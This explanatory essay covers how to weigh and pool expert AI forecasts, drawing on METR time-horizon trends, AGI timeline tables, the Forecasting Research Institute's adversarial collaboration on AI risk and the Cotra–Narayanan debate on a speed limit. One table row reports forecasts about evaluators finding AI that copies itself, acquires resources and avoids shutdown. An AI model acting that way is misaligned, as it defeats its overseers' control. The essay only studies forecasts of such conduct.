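| 25 / 25 / 50 | 40% | 45% |
| 80 / 10 / 10 | 71% | 55% |
| 0 / 50 / 50 | 25% | 37% |

With the stated forecasts, the answer ranges from 25% to 71%. The correction brings the three forecasts closer together, which narrows the range to between 37% and 55%. A reader with limited time should therefore check how each person's earlier forecasts turned out before arguing about who deserves more weight.

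### Comparing the answer with the trend

A reader can also ignore the experts and extend the trend. On METR's chart, the time horizon was 3.1 hours in May 2026. To reach 40 hours about 20 months later, it would have to double 3.7 times, or once every 5.4 months. METR's original 2025 analysis found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and closer to every four months in 2024.

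To turn a doubling time into a probability, the reader has to allow for error. The table assumes that the number of doublings follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one doubling.

| Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2027 | Chance of at least 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 99 hours | 90% |
| 5 months | 50 hours | 62% |
| 7 months | 22 hours | 20% |

The developer's 80% is near the top row, and the critic's 20% matches the bottom one. They might agree about every measurement so far and disagree only about whether the recent speed will last. Asking them about that directly would be more useful than adjusting the weight given to each forecast.

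The middle row's 62% is higher than the three experts' combined 49%. The reader shouldn't dismiss the trend for that reason, because in the 2022 tournament the median of everyone's forecasts was no more accurate than a rule that extended the trend. She also shouldn't multiply the odds as if the trend were separate evidence, because the experts have already seen it. Pooling 62% and 49% equally gives about 56%. Pooling with the slow trend instead gives 33%, and with the fast one 75%. She could reasonably report a chance of a little over half and add that anything from a third to three-quarters is defensible. By January 2028 she should know whether the event happened, and she can then adjust the weights for the next question.

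### The date of AGI

The same arithmetic works for AGI, but nobody can test the weights. The table shows three invented views of when AGI will arrive, all using the same definition. The first resembles the shortest timelines from company leaders. The others are loosely based on the AI Impacts survey and the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, though the real forecasts use different definitions. The last column averages the probabilities, which treats the problem as uncertainty about whose view is right.

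| AGI by | Developer | Survey | Panel | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50% | 15% | 3% | 23% |
| 2035 | 90% | 30% | 12% | 44% |
| 2040 | 95% | 45% | 21% | 54% |
| 2050 | 98% | 60% | 40% | 66% |
| 2065 | 99% | 72% | 60% | 77% |

The combined forecast gives AGI nearly a one-in-four chance of arriving by 2030 and the same chance of not arriving by 2065. It reaches 50% in about 2031 if the developer gets 80% of the weight and the others 10% each, and in about 2052 if the panel gets 80%. A record of similar forecasts could at least narrow the choice of weights for the time-horizon question, but no such record exists for AGI, and accuracy in forecasting benchmark results has so far been little help in judging whose AGI date is better.

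Reporting only the year in which the average reaches 50%, about 2038, would be a mistake. The developer expects AGI sooner than that and the others expect it later, and small changes in the weights move the date by years. The wide range describes what the reader knows more accurately, and it is still useful. A government that accepts it should have a plan that works if AGI arrives by 2030, but it shouldn't commit to spending that only makes sense if AGI arrives by then.

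The range should narrow as evidence arrives. Sarma and colleagues suggest that decision-makers choose in advance which events would make them revise their assumptions. Two of their examples are AI systems that independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, and a finding that AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Either would count against forecasts of longer timelines. They also want to know whether experts differ about facts, theories or values, because averaging their probabilities hides why they disagree.

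### An experiment in getting experts to agree

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of why people disagree about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the study in April and May 2023 as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. It brought together 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, who were AI safety researchers or generalists with a good knowledge of AI.

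The participants spent eight weeks reading, debating online and meeting opponents in video calls, most of them moderated. The median skeptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. By the end, each side could summarize the other's arguments well, but their forecasts hardly converged. The median skeptic went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant went from 25% to 20%. Some of that change had little to do with the debate, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously.

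The skeptics and the concerned participants mostly agreed that powerful AI was coming, but they disagreed about what would happen next and how fast. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the groups gave fairly similar chances that AI would do severe damage, such as halving the population or making life miserable: 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics.

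Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for forecasts on 33 shorter-term questions. Participants answered most of them in ten minutes or less, and later a few more in depth. The table shows some of the group medians.

| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens: concerned | Chance it happens: skeptics | Risk by 2100 if it does: concerned | Risk by 2100 if it does: skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
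| Major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| Experts accept a theoretical way to keep AI's goals in line with people's | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| US law requires testing of AI before release | 80% | 10% | 21% | 0.1% |
| US economy grows by 4% a year or more on average | 25% | 10% | 25% | 0.1% |

The question in the top row was one of the best for bringing the groups together. The concerned group thought the finding 25 times as likely as the skeptics did, so it would be strong evidence for the concerned group's view of AI's abilities. It would also raise the median skeptic's estimate of the risk tenfold. But Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

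The skeptics' own numbers help explain why. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1%, and would raise it to 1% after the finding, thinks the finding has a 1% chance of coming. If it doesn't come, her estimate falls only to about 0.09%. She can't expect to change her mind much, because a person at 0.1% can consistently give at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%. Anyone who starts close to zero needs either a very unlikely event or many smaller ones to move far.

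Other events would test the forecasters without settling their dispute. A law requiring tests would favor the concerned group's forecasts by eight to one, but the median person in each group said it wouldn't change their estimate of the risk. The same was true of fast economic growth. A long war between major powers would move the groups' estimates further apart, because it would raise the concerned group's estimates and barely affect the skeptics'.

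For each group, the most informative question was whether people on its own side would change their estimates. The median skeptic's estimate would rise to 1% if superforecasters as a group raised theirs to at least 5% by 2030. The median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6% if at least three of five named safety researchers halved theirs. This may be sensible, since people whose judgment you trust presumably change their minds for good reasons. But it means that everyone in a group can wait for the others to change their minds first.

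The study was small, and its organizers chose participants who disagreed strongly, so ordinary AI researchers might converge more. Staff at the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, helped choose the concerned group. Still, the result counts against the hope that developers and critics would agree if they talked for longer. The list of events that each side committed to in advance is more useful to a reader.

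### Cotra and Narayanan on the speed limit

*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* is an April 2025 conversation between Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at Open Philanthropy, about whether the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. Narayanan thinks it does, because an AI that books travel or runs part of a business has to learn from its failures in real organizations, which takes time and makes people reluctant to be test subjects. Cotra thought companies might get around this by training AI on games, computer code and simulations, where it can practice easily, and then having it apply what it learned elsewhere.

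"There is a speed limit" is too vague for a forecasting site, but Cotra kept proposing observations and asking whether they would change Narayanan's mind. He agreed to several:

- An agent that can shop or plan a wedding reliably, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell. He said this would be "super convincing", because he doesn't expect high costs to last.
- A general personal assistant in 2025 or 2026 that books flights and sends emails well enough for him to want to use it.
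- A real-world skill, such as driving or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client, that a company develops almost entirely in the laboratory.
- Records from inside AI companies showing that staff let AI lead teams, make purchasing decisions and move large sums of money.

Cotra was less explicit about what would change her mind, but she described a range from inventing one brilliant algorithm to collecting billions of examples for each job, and said being near the second end would be much safer. If AI companies still have to gather large amounts of new data for every occupation they enter, that would be evidence for Narayanan's view.

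They disagreed most about where the effects of AI would appear first. Cotra feared that companies would use AI mainly to speed up their own research, so the public would see little until the systems were very powerful. Narayanan predicted that the effect on everyone else would be gradual whatever happened inside the companies. METR found in October 2026 that research at Anthropic had sped up, as Cotra's account would lead us to expect. This doesn't refute Narayanan's account, because he had allowed for rapid change inside a company. Anthropic's report that Claude led 26% of its research work is closer to the last item on his list, but Claude was supervised, and the figure covers research rather than purchasing or management.

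A reader doesn't need access to a company for the other items. Few people used the booking agents of 2025, which fits Narayanan's expectations. If a reliable agent appears, the reader will also need to know how it was trained. If it learned from millions of real bookings, it would show that AI can overcome the obstacles he described, perhaps faster than he expected. An agent trained mostly in simulations would be evidence against the speed limit itself.
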